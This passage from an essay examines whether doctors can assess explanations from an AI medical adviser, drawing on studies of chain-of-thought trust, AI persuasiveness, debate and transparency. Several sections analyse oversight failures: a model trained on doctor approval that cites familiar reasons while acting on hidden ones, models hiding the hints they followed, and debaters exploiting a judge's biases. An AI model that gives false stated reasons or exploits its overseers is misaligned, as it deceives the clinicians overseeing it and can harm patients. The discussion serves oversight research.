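Some explanations seem to need no background knowledge. If a system outputs that 8,633 is not prime because it equals 89 × 97, anyone who can multiply can check the reason. This example also shows why Ghani is wrong to say that people who could judge a program's explanation wouldn't need the program. Finding the two factors takes much longer than multiplying them, so a person who can check a reason without help may still need help finding it.

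The same is true of longer proofs, if each step follows from earlier ones by a rule that the reader accepts. Duhem and Quine's point still holds, because she relies on other beliefs, such as the rules of arithmetic, but she already has those beliefs. Few explanations in medicine are like this, because a claim about drugs depends on what happens in patients.

A reader can also reject some reasons on principle. If a bank's system refuses a loan because of the applicant's race, the applicant can object without knowing anything about credit risk, because the refusal would be wrong even if race helped predict who repays. The doctor could reject "drug B came first on the list" almost as quickly.

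A reader can reject an explanation for relying on a forbidden reason only if the explanation mentions that reason. The victims' sex seems to have affected GPT-5.2's choice of which pedestrians a car should hit, but its explanation didn't mention sex. Rejecting a forbidden reason also doesn't help the reader judge whether the permitted ones are sound.

Even a reason that looks obviously bad may be a good one, depending on the facts. Ghani told Xu that people would be suspicious of a medical model whose predictions relied heavily on the day of the week patients were admitted, but that the hospital might have a real and unacceptable pattern to investigate. Patients admitted at weekends might do worse, perhaps because there are fewer staff. The day of admission would then be a good reason to predict a poor outcome, though it still wouldn't justify giving someone drug B.

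Even the use of race isn't always simple to judge. For years, the standard formulas American laboratories used to estimate kidney filtration rates included an adjustment for Black patients. In 2021, a task force of kidney specialists recommended a formula without the adjustment, after reviewing the evidence and the likely effects on patients. Someone could object on principle to using race this way without that review, but couldn't tell from the principle alone how removing the adjustment would affect each patient's treatment.

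### How much of the knowledge bears on one output

A more general objection is that the doctor doesn't need to know everything the system knows. Nearly all of what it learned in training is irrelevant to this patient, and she already shares most of the beliefs that do matter, such as that drugs travel in the blood. She may need to look up only how the body clears each drug and whether B works against this infection to judge the explanation about the kidneys.

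This is a good answer when a recommendation depends on a few important facts, but a weaker one when it depends on many small ones. Suppose 40 independent clues in a patient's record each favour drug B slightly, with an r of 1.1. One clue would raise the probability that B is better only from 0.5 to about 0.52. All 40 together have an r of 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45, which would raise it to 0.98. If the doctor knew enough to confirm five of the clues and had no opinion on the rest, she would get to about 0.62.

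A faithful explanation could list all 40 clues on one page, but she would have to know or find out something about nearly every one to share the system's confidence. If the explanation listed only the best five, she would not know why the system was so sure. Claude's parallel rules of thumb in medicine suggest that real systems may well work like this.

The developer could simplify the doctor's task by finding out which clues matter for the choice between A and B. If removing any 20 of them left the recommendation unchanged, the doctor could judge whichever 20 she knew most about. But if the clues for A and B were nearly balanced, a few that she couldn't judge might determine the recommendation.

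### Asking for the missing pieces

The system doesn't have to put everything into its first explanation. The doctor can ask how it knows that the blood pattern predicts failure, and then ask about the answer. In the example with the three readers, one well-chosen question could raise her probability from 0.6 to 0.9 if she confirmed that the pattern was real, or lower it to 0.5 if she found that it was an accident of the records.

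Each answer is another claim she has to judge, but she can stop when she reaches claims she already accepts or can look up. How long that takes depends on the subject and the reader. If every claim rests on three others, and she reaches such claims after four rounds of questions, she has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 further claims to consider. She could concentrate on the ones she doubted, and a hospital could have a team examine the claims once for all its doctors.

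The doctor can quickly answer her questions about the kidneys with a drug reference book. For the blood values, the last answer she gets may be that the pattern held in the records the model learned from. She can understand that answer, but she can't tell whether it is true without the records, or whether the pattern will hold in her own patients without testing it.

She also can't ask about a fact she doesn't know exists. If drug B had caused problems in patients who take a certain herbal remedy, the system could answer all her questions correctly without mentioning these problems. A second system assigned to argue for drug A might bring them up.

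Whether a system volunteers such facts may depend on its training. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses a proposal to reward a system both for actions its overseer approves of and for informative explanations of them. Saunders points out that the two rewards conflict whenever a good explanation would make the overseer think less of the action. Suppose a full explanation of the advice earned 3 points for being informative and 4 for the doctor's approval, and a vaguer one earned 1 and 9. The vaguer explanation would score higher, 10 points to 7, so training would encourage the system to leave out what the doctor most needed to hear.

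### Where the argument still holds

These objections show that a reader without the system's background knowledge can sometimes judge its explanations. But she cannot judge a faithful explanation if the link between the stated reason and the advice depends on facts she doesn't know and can't check in the time she has.

A reader who can't judge an explanation now may be able to later. The doctor can't judge the blood pattern today, but she could if another hospital tested it and published the results. Even then, the patient might never be able to judge it personally. The difficulty will last longest where a system predicts better than any expert by combining many weak clues, because there may be no one who can teach the reader how much weight those clues deserve.

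The time available can matter as much as the reader's expertise. A doctor with an urgent case can check the explanation about the kidneys in a drug reference before she prescribes. To check the explanation about the blood values, she would need to know what happened to other patients with the same pattern who took drug A.

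## Ways to check an explanation without knowing what the system knows

A doctor who has no data on the six blood values might still judge whether the system's explanation sounds right. Researchers have tested how well people do this by showing them both right and wrong advice and recording which advice they accept. A useful explanation should lead people to accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong.

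### Reading an explanation unaided

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates and showed each one eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. A model had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems themselves. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged accurately.

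| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought persuade people without informing them. Their results are a little more favorable than that, since people who read the chain of thought accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. But reading it didn't help them catch errors. People who read the arguments for and against caught the most errors, but each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so a difference of 7 points could easily be chance.

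Participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83.0 per cent of the time for the one-sided argument and 56.5 per cent for the chain of thought. But a different model wrote the one-sided argument after the answer existed, so the argument could not have helped produce that answer.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI gave correct advice in 75 per cent of trials. Some participants saw only its overall advice. Others also saw an explanation and separate advice based on each type of data. The fuller version raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 67.8 to 77.4 per cent, but it lowered the share of incorrect advice that they rejected from 43.8 to 35.4 per cent. The overall rates of appropriate responses were

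advice alone: 0.75 × 67.8 + 0.25 × 43.8 = 61.8 per cent

fuller version: 0.75 × 77.4 + 0.25 × 35.4 = 66.9 per cent

The fuller version did better because most of the advice was correct. If the AI had been right only 40 per cent of the time and people had behaved the same way, the rates would have been 53.4 and 52.2 per cent, and the fuller version would have done slightly worse.

Doctors may respond similarly. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Those who read a step-by-step explanation from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis. Doctors followed wrong diagnoses 30.4 per cent of the time with the step-by-step explanation and 25.0 to 30.6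 per cent of the time without it, though Spitzer and colleagues think the explanations helped them spot the model's errors. Doctors did follow correct diagnoses more often with the explanation. GPT-4 also got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, which would have helped the doctors even if they had ignored its reasoning.

Another group of radiologists saw five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. When the first diagnosis was wrong, they chose it in 63.3 to 80.0 per cent of cases. Listing alternatives is therefore not enough to make people question an AI's preferred answer.

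An explanation can help a reader catch errors if she has what she needs to check it. The experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) included questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. These questions typically ask what follows from a short passage. People who saw only the AI's answer recovered from its errors 27.5 per cent of the time. With a language model's explanation, the rate was 47.5 per cent, and people also agreed with more of the AI's correct answers. A reader can check an LSAT explanation against the passage, much as the doctor can check the claim about kidneys against a drug reference book.

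Expertise helps too, but it doesn't fully protect people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the later ones.

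*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and adding a chain of thought did not restore it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians in a simulated intensive care unit changed a dose in 46 per cent of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion.

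People may miss errors partly because they judge the reasoning by its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in a model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when researchers had put errors into its reasoning. A doctor who already prefers drug B may therefore be especially likely to miss a mistake in the argument for it.

### Reading a chain of thought as a record

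Readers may also misunderstand how the parts of a chain of thought depend on one another. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with chains of thought that two open models had written for school arithmetic problems. The researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. The researchers then asked 80 graduates to pick the influential sentence from four candidates.

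The participants were right 29 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 per cent. Nobody reached 50 per cent, and people who spent longer on a question did no better. The most popular choice was right for only 40 per cent of the questions.

One problem asked how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." It still wrote this when Levy and colleagues deleted an earlier sentence that restated the problem, though a reader might expect it to depend on that sentence, which included the length of a sprint. The model wrote something else only when they deleted "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

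This result is weaker evidence against chains of thought than it first appears. The model could still read the length of a sprint in the original problem, so it didn't need the restatement. And the sentence about breaking the problem down may have affected only what the model wrote next, not its final answer. Levy and colleagues tested whether sentences influenced each other, but the doctor wants to know what influenced the recommendation. Their experiment does show that she can't identify the important steps in a chain of thought just by looking at which steps seem to follow from others.

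### Why being convinced is weak evidence

The doctor may find an explanation convincing because it is sound, or because the system writes persuasively. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive current models are. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

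The AI systems seem to have won by making more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the speed and message length of a human debater, it made about 12 claims and was only as persuasive as debaters who had trained against the AI. The average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent.

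Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Persuasion also affected what people did. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

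The hospital differs from these experiments because nobody told its system to persuade, and a doctor knows more about medicine than most people know about policy. The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But the doctor prescribes on the day she reads the explanation. If a long explanation with many facts about drug A convinces her, she should still check some of those facts before relying on it.

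Checking that an explanation is consistent isn't enough. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested models on two engineering tasks, and their explanations were coherent in both. In one task, the models often chose actions that worked but misidentified why. In the other, they often diagnosed a problem correctly but failed to fix it.

### Debate between models

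Readers in Palod and colleagues' study did best with arguments on both sides. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is a more ambitious version of this idea. In the hospital, one system would argue for drug B and another for drug A, taking turns to attack each other's weakest claims until the doctor decided which had won. Developers would train both systems to win.

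The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If the system arguing for B cited the blood pattern, its opponent might reply that the pattern came from a single hospital's records. The doctor could settle that by checking where the records came from, without understanding how six blood values predict anything. She would still need to understand the final disagreement and rely on the opponent to find the strongest objection.

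Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about long stories. The debating models could read the story, but the judges couldn't, and a tool checked whether the debaters' quotations came from it. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without any help. Language model judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without further training, for example by generating several arguments for each turn and using the one that a model rated most persuasive. This made the judges more accurate, perhaps because it is easier to persuade with real evidence to quote.

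Judges could trust the verified quotations and had no strong opinions about the stories, but people often do have opinions about medicine. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 per cent overall, while consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed, lowered it by 1.3 per cent.

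*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, on questions chosen so that judges wouldn't already know the answers. In the main result, debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A smaller rise on related subtopics, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant. When weaker language models acted as judges, debate sometimes raised their accuracy, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference. Advanced systems may also learn to exploit a judge's biases, which the paper calls judge hacking.

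Other work is more optimistic about weak AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether a critic's arguments help a weaker model decide if a stronger model's answer deserves a reward during training. But it cites experiments with four oversight games in which oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. Debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but its success rate fell too.

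### Arguments too long to check

Debate can fail even between equally capable systems. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described obfuscated arguments, a problem they had encountered in debates between people. One debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion, and neither debater knows where the error is. The honest debater can truthfully say that the argument must contain an error but can't point to it. A dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can't tell whom to believe.

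For example, the system arguing for drug A might present 200 steps of statistical reasoning about the blood values, with an error in one step. A doctor who checked one step at random would have a 1 in 200 chance of finding the error.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator assigns each one a probability of being true, instead of having to identify which one is false. The prover then picks one of these claims and marks its probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim.

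Suppose the estimator gives each of the 200 steps a probability of 0.995. If the steps are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the whole argument has a probability of 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The estimator can therefore doubt the conclusion without finding the error.

A simplified scoring rule shows why the prover can't easily exploit this. Say there are 200 steps, one of them false, and each is estimated to be true with probability 0.995. The prover picks a step that it says deserves a higher probability, and its score is the truth (1 if the step is true, 0 if false) minus the estimate. It gains 0.005 if the step is true and loses 0.995 if it is false. If it can't tell which step is false, it gains nothing on average, because 199 × 0.005 = 0.995.

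The theoretical guarantee for this kind of debate applies only when arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. The 200-step argument is not stable. If the estimator had given each step a probability of 0.999, the probability of the whole argument would have come to about 0.82. An argument that relied on several separate lines of evidence would be more stable, because one wrong step would matter less. The guarantee also assumes that the judge is right about the simplest claims, and a doctor may be wrong about them if they concern blood chemistry.

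### Formal proof

A long mathematical argument can be written as a formal proof, in which every step follows a rule that a computer program can check. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. The reader doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, or even to follow it.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. A computer can check the Lean proofs without a mathematician's help, while reviewing that many manuscripts by hand would take mathematicians a long time.

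But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not mean what the reader thinks it does. Lean's standard subtraction for natural numbers never goes below zero, so 30 − 40 equals 0. One can therefore prove in Lean that a patient's filtration rate minus 40 is never negative, if both numbers have the natural number type. A doctor who took this to be a claim about ordinary arithmetic would be wrong. The reader has to understand the statement and the definitions it uses, and check that the proof doesn't assume anything extra. This usually involves much less text than the proof, but it can require an expert.

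In the hospital, a formal proof could confirm that a certain dose of drug A would reach a harmful level, given equations for how quickly the kidneys remove it. It couldn't confirm that the equations are right for this patient, or that the system used them to choose drug B. The system could have chosen drug B because of the drug list and then written a valid proof about kidneys.

### Teaching the reader

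Developers could try to give the reader some of the system's knowledge instead of finding a check that requires less knowledge. Lisa Schut and colleagues did this with chess in a 2025 *PNAS* study, using AlphaZero, a program that had learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games.

The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from inferior ones. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions, which suggested that it was teachable, and if it contained something missing from human games. They tested for the second condition by comparing AlphaZero's activations on its own games with its activations on human ones.

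Four leading grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in those positions, and chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the new positions than in the first set.

The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the teaching. The new positions might also have been easier for these players. A grandmaster who chooses AlphaZero's move more often hasn't necessarily learned the same concept as AlphaZero, and may have noticed a simpler rule that works in those positions.

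The doctor could learn about the blood pattern in a similar way, from the records of patients with and without it. But if the pattern were an accident of the system's training records, she would learn the same mistake from lessons based on the system's recommendations. Chess players can test an idea by playing it against a strong program, but the doctor would need to know how real patients had done on each drug, which she can't learn from the recommendations alone.

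### Finding the source of a claim

The doctor might judge the explanation better if she saw the texts behind it. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, can search trillions of tokens of a model's training text in seconds to find word-for-word matches with the model's output. If the system wrote "drug A leaves the body through the kidneys", OLMoTrace might find that sentence in a pharmacology textbook and show her the surrounding text.

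The textbook may not be why the model wrote the sentence. If 500 training texts contained the same fact, removing the textbook would probably have changed nothing. The model could also have learned the fact from texts that expressed it in other words, which a search for exact matches would miss. Even if the textbook taught the model the fact about drug A, this wouldn't show that the fact led it to recommend drug B.

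Influence functions come closer to measuring causes. They estimate how the model's output would change if a training text had counted slightly more during training:

influence of text z ≈ −∇f(w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w)

Here w stands for the model's weights, f measures how likely the model is to produce the output, and L(z, w) measures how badly the model predicts text z. ∇ shows how each quantity changes as the weights change, and H describes how the total training error curves around the current weights. A text has a positive influence if giving it more importance in training would change the weights in a way that makes the output more likely.

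In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic approximated this calculation for models with up to 52 billion weights. For the larger models, the most influential texts often shared the output's theme rather than its wording, so a search for matching phrases would miss them. But the method relies on several approximations, and it estimates the effect of small changes in how much a text counts. It doesn't directly show what would have happened if the developer had trained the model without any of the 500 texts about drug A.

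OLMoTrace works because its developers published their models' training data. A hospital that uses a closed model can't search the data itself, though it could ask the supplier to do so. The doctor would still have to decide whether the source was reliable. If she only wants to know whether the claim about kidneys is true, she can check a good textbook, even if it had no effect on the model.

### Giving the explanation to other models

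In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested explanations without a human reader. They took one model's chain of thought, removed any statement of the answer, and gave the rest to another model in place of its own reasoning. If an explanation contains good reasons for an answer, it should lead other models to the same answer. The simulatability tests of Mayne and colleagues instead measure whether an explanation helps predict the original model's answers to other questions.

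Pal and colleagues tested five open models on 100 questions that required medical calculations, such as working out a clinical score from a patient's notes. Shared explanations raised how often the models agreed with one another from 25 to 66 per cent. Accuracy improved much less. On average, the models were right 29 per cent of the time without any reasoning, 32 per cent with their own reasoning, and 39 per cent with explanations from GPT-OSS-20B, one of the better models.

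A bad explanation could also mislead a better model. GPT-OSS-20B got 45 per cent of the questions right with no reasoning, but only 24 per cent when given explanations from the smallest model. Sometimes the same explanation led several models to the same wrong answer.

Training a model can increase agreement among other models that read its explanations without making their answers more accurate. After Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on medical calculations, this agreement rose from 11 to 39 per cent, while the other models' average accuracy went from 30 to 29 per cent. In a survey, 15 computer science and healthcare researchers also seemed to prefer explanations that produced agreement more than those that produced correct answers, although the survey compared only four ways of generating explanations.

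Agreement is therefore better evidence that an explanation is clear than that it is sound. The hospital could make the test more informative by including a deliberately false explanation. Suppose three other models recommend drug B after reading that the patient's kidneys are weak. If they still recommend B when the explanation wrongly says that the liver clears drug A and the kidneys clear drug B, they aren't checking its medical claims, so their agreement is little evidence that those claims are true.

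### The methods applied to drug B

The methods differ in what they leave for the doctor to judge, and each works differently for the two explanations.

| Method | "The kidneys are weak, and they clear drug A" | "Six blood values predict that drug A will fail" | What the doctor still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | An opponent might point out that the infection is in the bladder, where drug A works well | An opponent might point out that nobody has tested the pattern elsewhere | The ability to judge the final disagreement |
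| Formal proof | Can confirm how far the drug would build up under given equations | Can confirm that the prediction follows from a given formula | Evidence that the equations or formula apply to real patients |
| Teaching | A short lesson in pharmacology is enough | Practice cases could teach her to recognise the pattern | Evidence that the pattern is real |
| Tracing | Would probably find many texts on drug A | Might find only scattered patient records, or nothing | The ability to judge the sources |
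| Other models | They can compare the claim with what they learned about drug A | They may accept the claim without being able to check it | Grounds for thinking that they don't all share the same error |

A doctor can check the explanation about the kidneys more quickly in an ordinary drug reference than with any of these methods. Debate would mainly help by raising facts the doctor hadn't thought to look up. For the explanation about the blood values, most of the methods eventually lead to the question of what happened to other patients with that pattern.

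The hospital may be able to answer that from its own records. Suppose drug A normally fails in 30 per cent of patients with this infection but, according to the system, fails in 60 per cent of those with the pattern. If the hospital finds 50 earlier patients who had the pattern and took drug A, it should expect about 15 failures if the pattern makes no difference and about 30 if the system is right. If the pattern made no difference, 30 failures would rarely occur by chance. The hospital could do this without knowing how the system found the pattern or why the pattern predicts failure.

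The records could still mislead if doctors had mostly given drug A to sicker patients, because more of those patients would have done badly on any drug. A second system arguing for drug A would have a reason to look for this problem and point it out. The doctor could then compare how ill the patients were when they started treatment, which she is trained to judge.

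## Whether transparency about reasons still serves a purpose

If the hospital's records confirm that drug A usually fails in patients with the blood pattern, the doctor can rely on the system's advice without understanding how the system reached it. She may then wonder why she should read its explanations. Some philosophers think demanding reasons from experts does harm, or does little good, when the audience lacks the experts' knowledge. Others think people are owed reasons even for accurate decisions.

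### Reasons made for outsiders

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill warned that people who know their words will become public may "massage the truth". C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that publicity can also change what experts do. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts, who often can't follow their actual reasons. This puts pressure on experts to offer reasons that outsiders can follow, which distorts both what they say and how they act.

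Some of experts' reasons take training to assess even when fully written out, such as a statistician's grounds for distrusting a result. Others are hard to write out at all. For example, a skilled paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby is ill from its skin tone, movement and eye contact.

Nguyen distinguishes three effects of the pressure. In deception, experts act on their real reasons and invent others for the public. In limitation, they act only when they can find a genuine public justification. In guidance, they start to base their choices on the public reasons themselves. One of his examples is the National Endowment for the Arts, an American funding body that Congress criticised because the plays it supported sold few tickets. Its officials could have responded with limitation, by picking the best plays from those with decent sales, or with guidance, by picking plays because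 they sold.

He is writing about people, but the argument also applies to a model whose developer rewards it when doctors approve of its advice and explanations. Suppose the model could learn any of three policies, with these results for every 100 patients:

| What the system uses to choose | What it tells the doctor | Patients who get the better drug | Answers that doctors approve |
|---|---|---|---|
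| The blood pattern | The blood pattern | 90 | 60 |
| The blood pattern | A familiar reason, such as weak kidneys | 90 | 95 |
| Familiar reasons only | Those reasons | 80 | 95 |

Rewarding approval would steer the model away from the accurate and honest policy in the top row and towards the other two equally. If the developer also rewarded good results for patients, the model would do best by using the blood pattern but citing the kidneys as its reason, which is deception. The developer might then rerun the model on altered records, catch the false explanations and penalise them. That could push the model towards using only familiar reasons, in which case ten more patients in every hundred would get the worse drug. Nguyen describes the same progression in human experts, who start to change their decisions when overseers can check the stated reasons independently and deception becomes harder.

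Some evidence supports the deceptive policy. When Anthropic rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often argued for those answers without mentioning the hints. But the experiment rewarded the models for their answers, not for a reader's approval, so it shows only that training can separate a model's stated reasons from its real ones.

Unlike the head of an arts agency, a developer can reward the model for how patients fare and leave the explanation out of the reward. The explanations might then be harder to read, but training would do less to make them agreeable. The developer could also have specialists judge the explanations. Nguyen calls this expert-aimed transparency, and gives the example of a philosophy department that sends its students' essays to another department for assessment. This would expose a department that had gone wrong, but would not satisfy a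 legislator who thought all philosophy was worthless. Similarly, specialists in blood tests could catch a misuse of the blood pattern but might share their field's mistakes about it.

Publishing results instead of reasons would be less intrusive but would not avoid the problem, because somebody has to choose which results to count, and outsiders tend to choose badly. The watchdog Charity Navigator long rated charities largely on how little they spent on overheads, and charities responded by employing too few people to do their work well. A hospital that judged its AI system by how soon patients went home might similarly favour a drug that relieves symptoms quickly but lets the infection return.

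Nguyen doesn't want to abolish transparency, because although it inhibits skill, it also exposes bias and corruption. He thinks it is easiest to justify when the experts lack some of the expertise a decision needs. COMPAS's developers, whose program predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had to choose between conceptions of fairness, and knowing about machine learning doesn't make anyone an expert on fairness. In medicine, patients know best what they value. If drug B works faster but would leave a patient too tired to look after her children, she can judge better than the doctor or the system how much that matters. So it helps her to know that the system recommended B for its speed, even if she can't assess the pharmacology.

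### Disclosure that its audience can't assess

O'Neill herself later objected that disclosing information is not the same as communicating it. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), she says that transparency only puts content in the public domain, where it is often not "accessible, intelligible, or assessable" to people with less time or knowledge. In *Accountability, trust and informed consent in medical practice and research* (O'Neill, 2004), she had already asked whether duties of transparency in medicine were any more than duties to disclose, which overlook the need for genuine communication.

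In a speech to auditors, *What makes a Good Auditor?* (O'Neill), she explains why this matters. People should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, rather than simply to trust more, and for that they need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability that they can assess. Other people's trust is poor evidence. In a 2007 British poll, 90 per cent of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, but a patient can learn very little from this about her own doctor. Professional investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions. If a hospital's doctors like using an AI system, the hospital can't infer from this that the system deserves trust.

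By this standard, complete disclosure would be nearly useless to the patient. A complete account of what a capable system does has to be very long, and she could not assess it even if the hospital gave it to her.

But she doesn't have to assess it herself. O'Neill grants that transparency gives institutions an incentive to meet the expected standards. A supplier that has to publish its system's error rates may correct the worst errors before publication. One specialist who finds a fault in the published material can also warn every hospital that uses the system. O'Neill's objection is much stronger against disclosure that nobody can assess than against disclosure that only a few people can.

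*Medicine is Patriarchal, But Alternative Medicine is Not the Answer* quotes O'Neill's proposal that patients who consent to treatment should be able to judge that nobody is deceiving them, and should have "extendable information", meaning easy access to the more specific information behind each answer. A language model is well suited to providing this because the patient can keep asking it questions.

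The same article points out that people test a new claim against what they already believe. It criticises alternative medicine for making claims that don't fit people's most basic assumptions about the world, so patients have no way to expose a false one. Likewise, more detail about the blood pattern would help the patient only if it led to something that she, or someone she trusts, could check.

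### Relying on experts without their reasons

If outsiders can't assess an expert's reasons, perhaps they should look for evidence that the expert is reliable. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as she has good reason to think someone else does. Thinking for herself might even be less rational, because she would probably do it worse. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone.

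The doctor already does this when she accepts a blood count from the laboratory. But the laboratory's staff understand how they obtained the count, and other specialists can question them. When the system relies on the blood pattern, perhaps nobody has the evidence in Hardwig's sense. The doctor therefore needs grounds for trusting the system that don't depend on anyone understanding its reasons.

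In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman identified five possible sources of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two experts who disagree. Some of these apply better to AI systems than others.

| Goldman's source of evidence | How well it works for the drug system |
|---|---|
| The arguments the experts give | Poorly, unless the doctor can check the claims |
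| Agreement from other experts | Poorly, if the other systems learned from similar data |
| Appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including credentials | Fairly well, if the appraisers tested it on this kind of decision |
| The experts' interests and biases | Well for the supplier's interests, poorly for goals learned in training |
| The experts' past record | Best, if the hospital has records of similar cases |

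Goldman thought that a novice who couldn't follow the experts' arguments might still learn something from how they performed in a debate, such as which of them had an answer to every objection. This was never strong evidence, and it is weaker for language models, which can quickly produce a confident answer to almost any objection. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems persuaded people by making far more factual claims than human debaters could.

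Agreement is valuable only if the advisers are at least partly independent. Suppose the doctor starts with no preference between the drugs, and each of three systems recommends the better one 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and all three recommend drug B, the probability that B is better is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 0.98. If they learned from the same texts and always make the same mistakes, the probability stays at 0.8, however many systems she consults. Goldman made the same point about followers who repeat what a guru tells them.

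Credentials also mean less for a machine. A person who passes a medical exam has usually acquired many abilities that the exam doesn't test, whereas a language model may pass because similar questions were in its training data. As for interests, the hospital can find out whether the company that makes drug B pays the supplier, but it can't easily find out whether training has made the system tend to please doctors.

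That leaves the past record. In Goldman's example, a novice can't assess an astronomer's calculation of when an eclipse will occur, but she can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Much medical advice can eventually be checked in the same way, and a system that advises on thousands of patients builds up a record quickly.

The record has gaps, though. The hospital sees how a patient does on the drug she took, but not how she would have done on the other. If the supplier replaces the model, the old record may no longer apply. A good overall record is also weak evidence about unusual patients. If the system has advised on only 20 pregnant women and made no mistakes, its true error rate for them could still be as high as 14 per cent, since a system with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting 20 in a row right.

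### Accuracy before explanation in medicine

Alex John London applied this way of thinking to medical AI in "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions" (2019). He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Medicine's theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment may fail despite a convincing rationale or succeed without one. London concluded that hospitals should care more about whether a system has been carefully tested for a particular task than about whether anyone can explain its advice.

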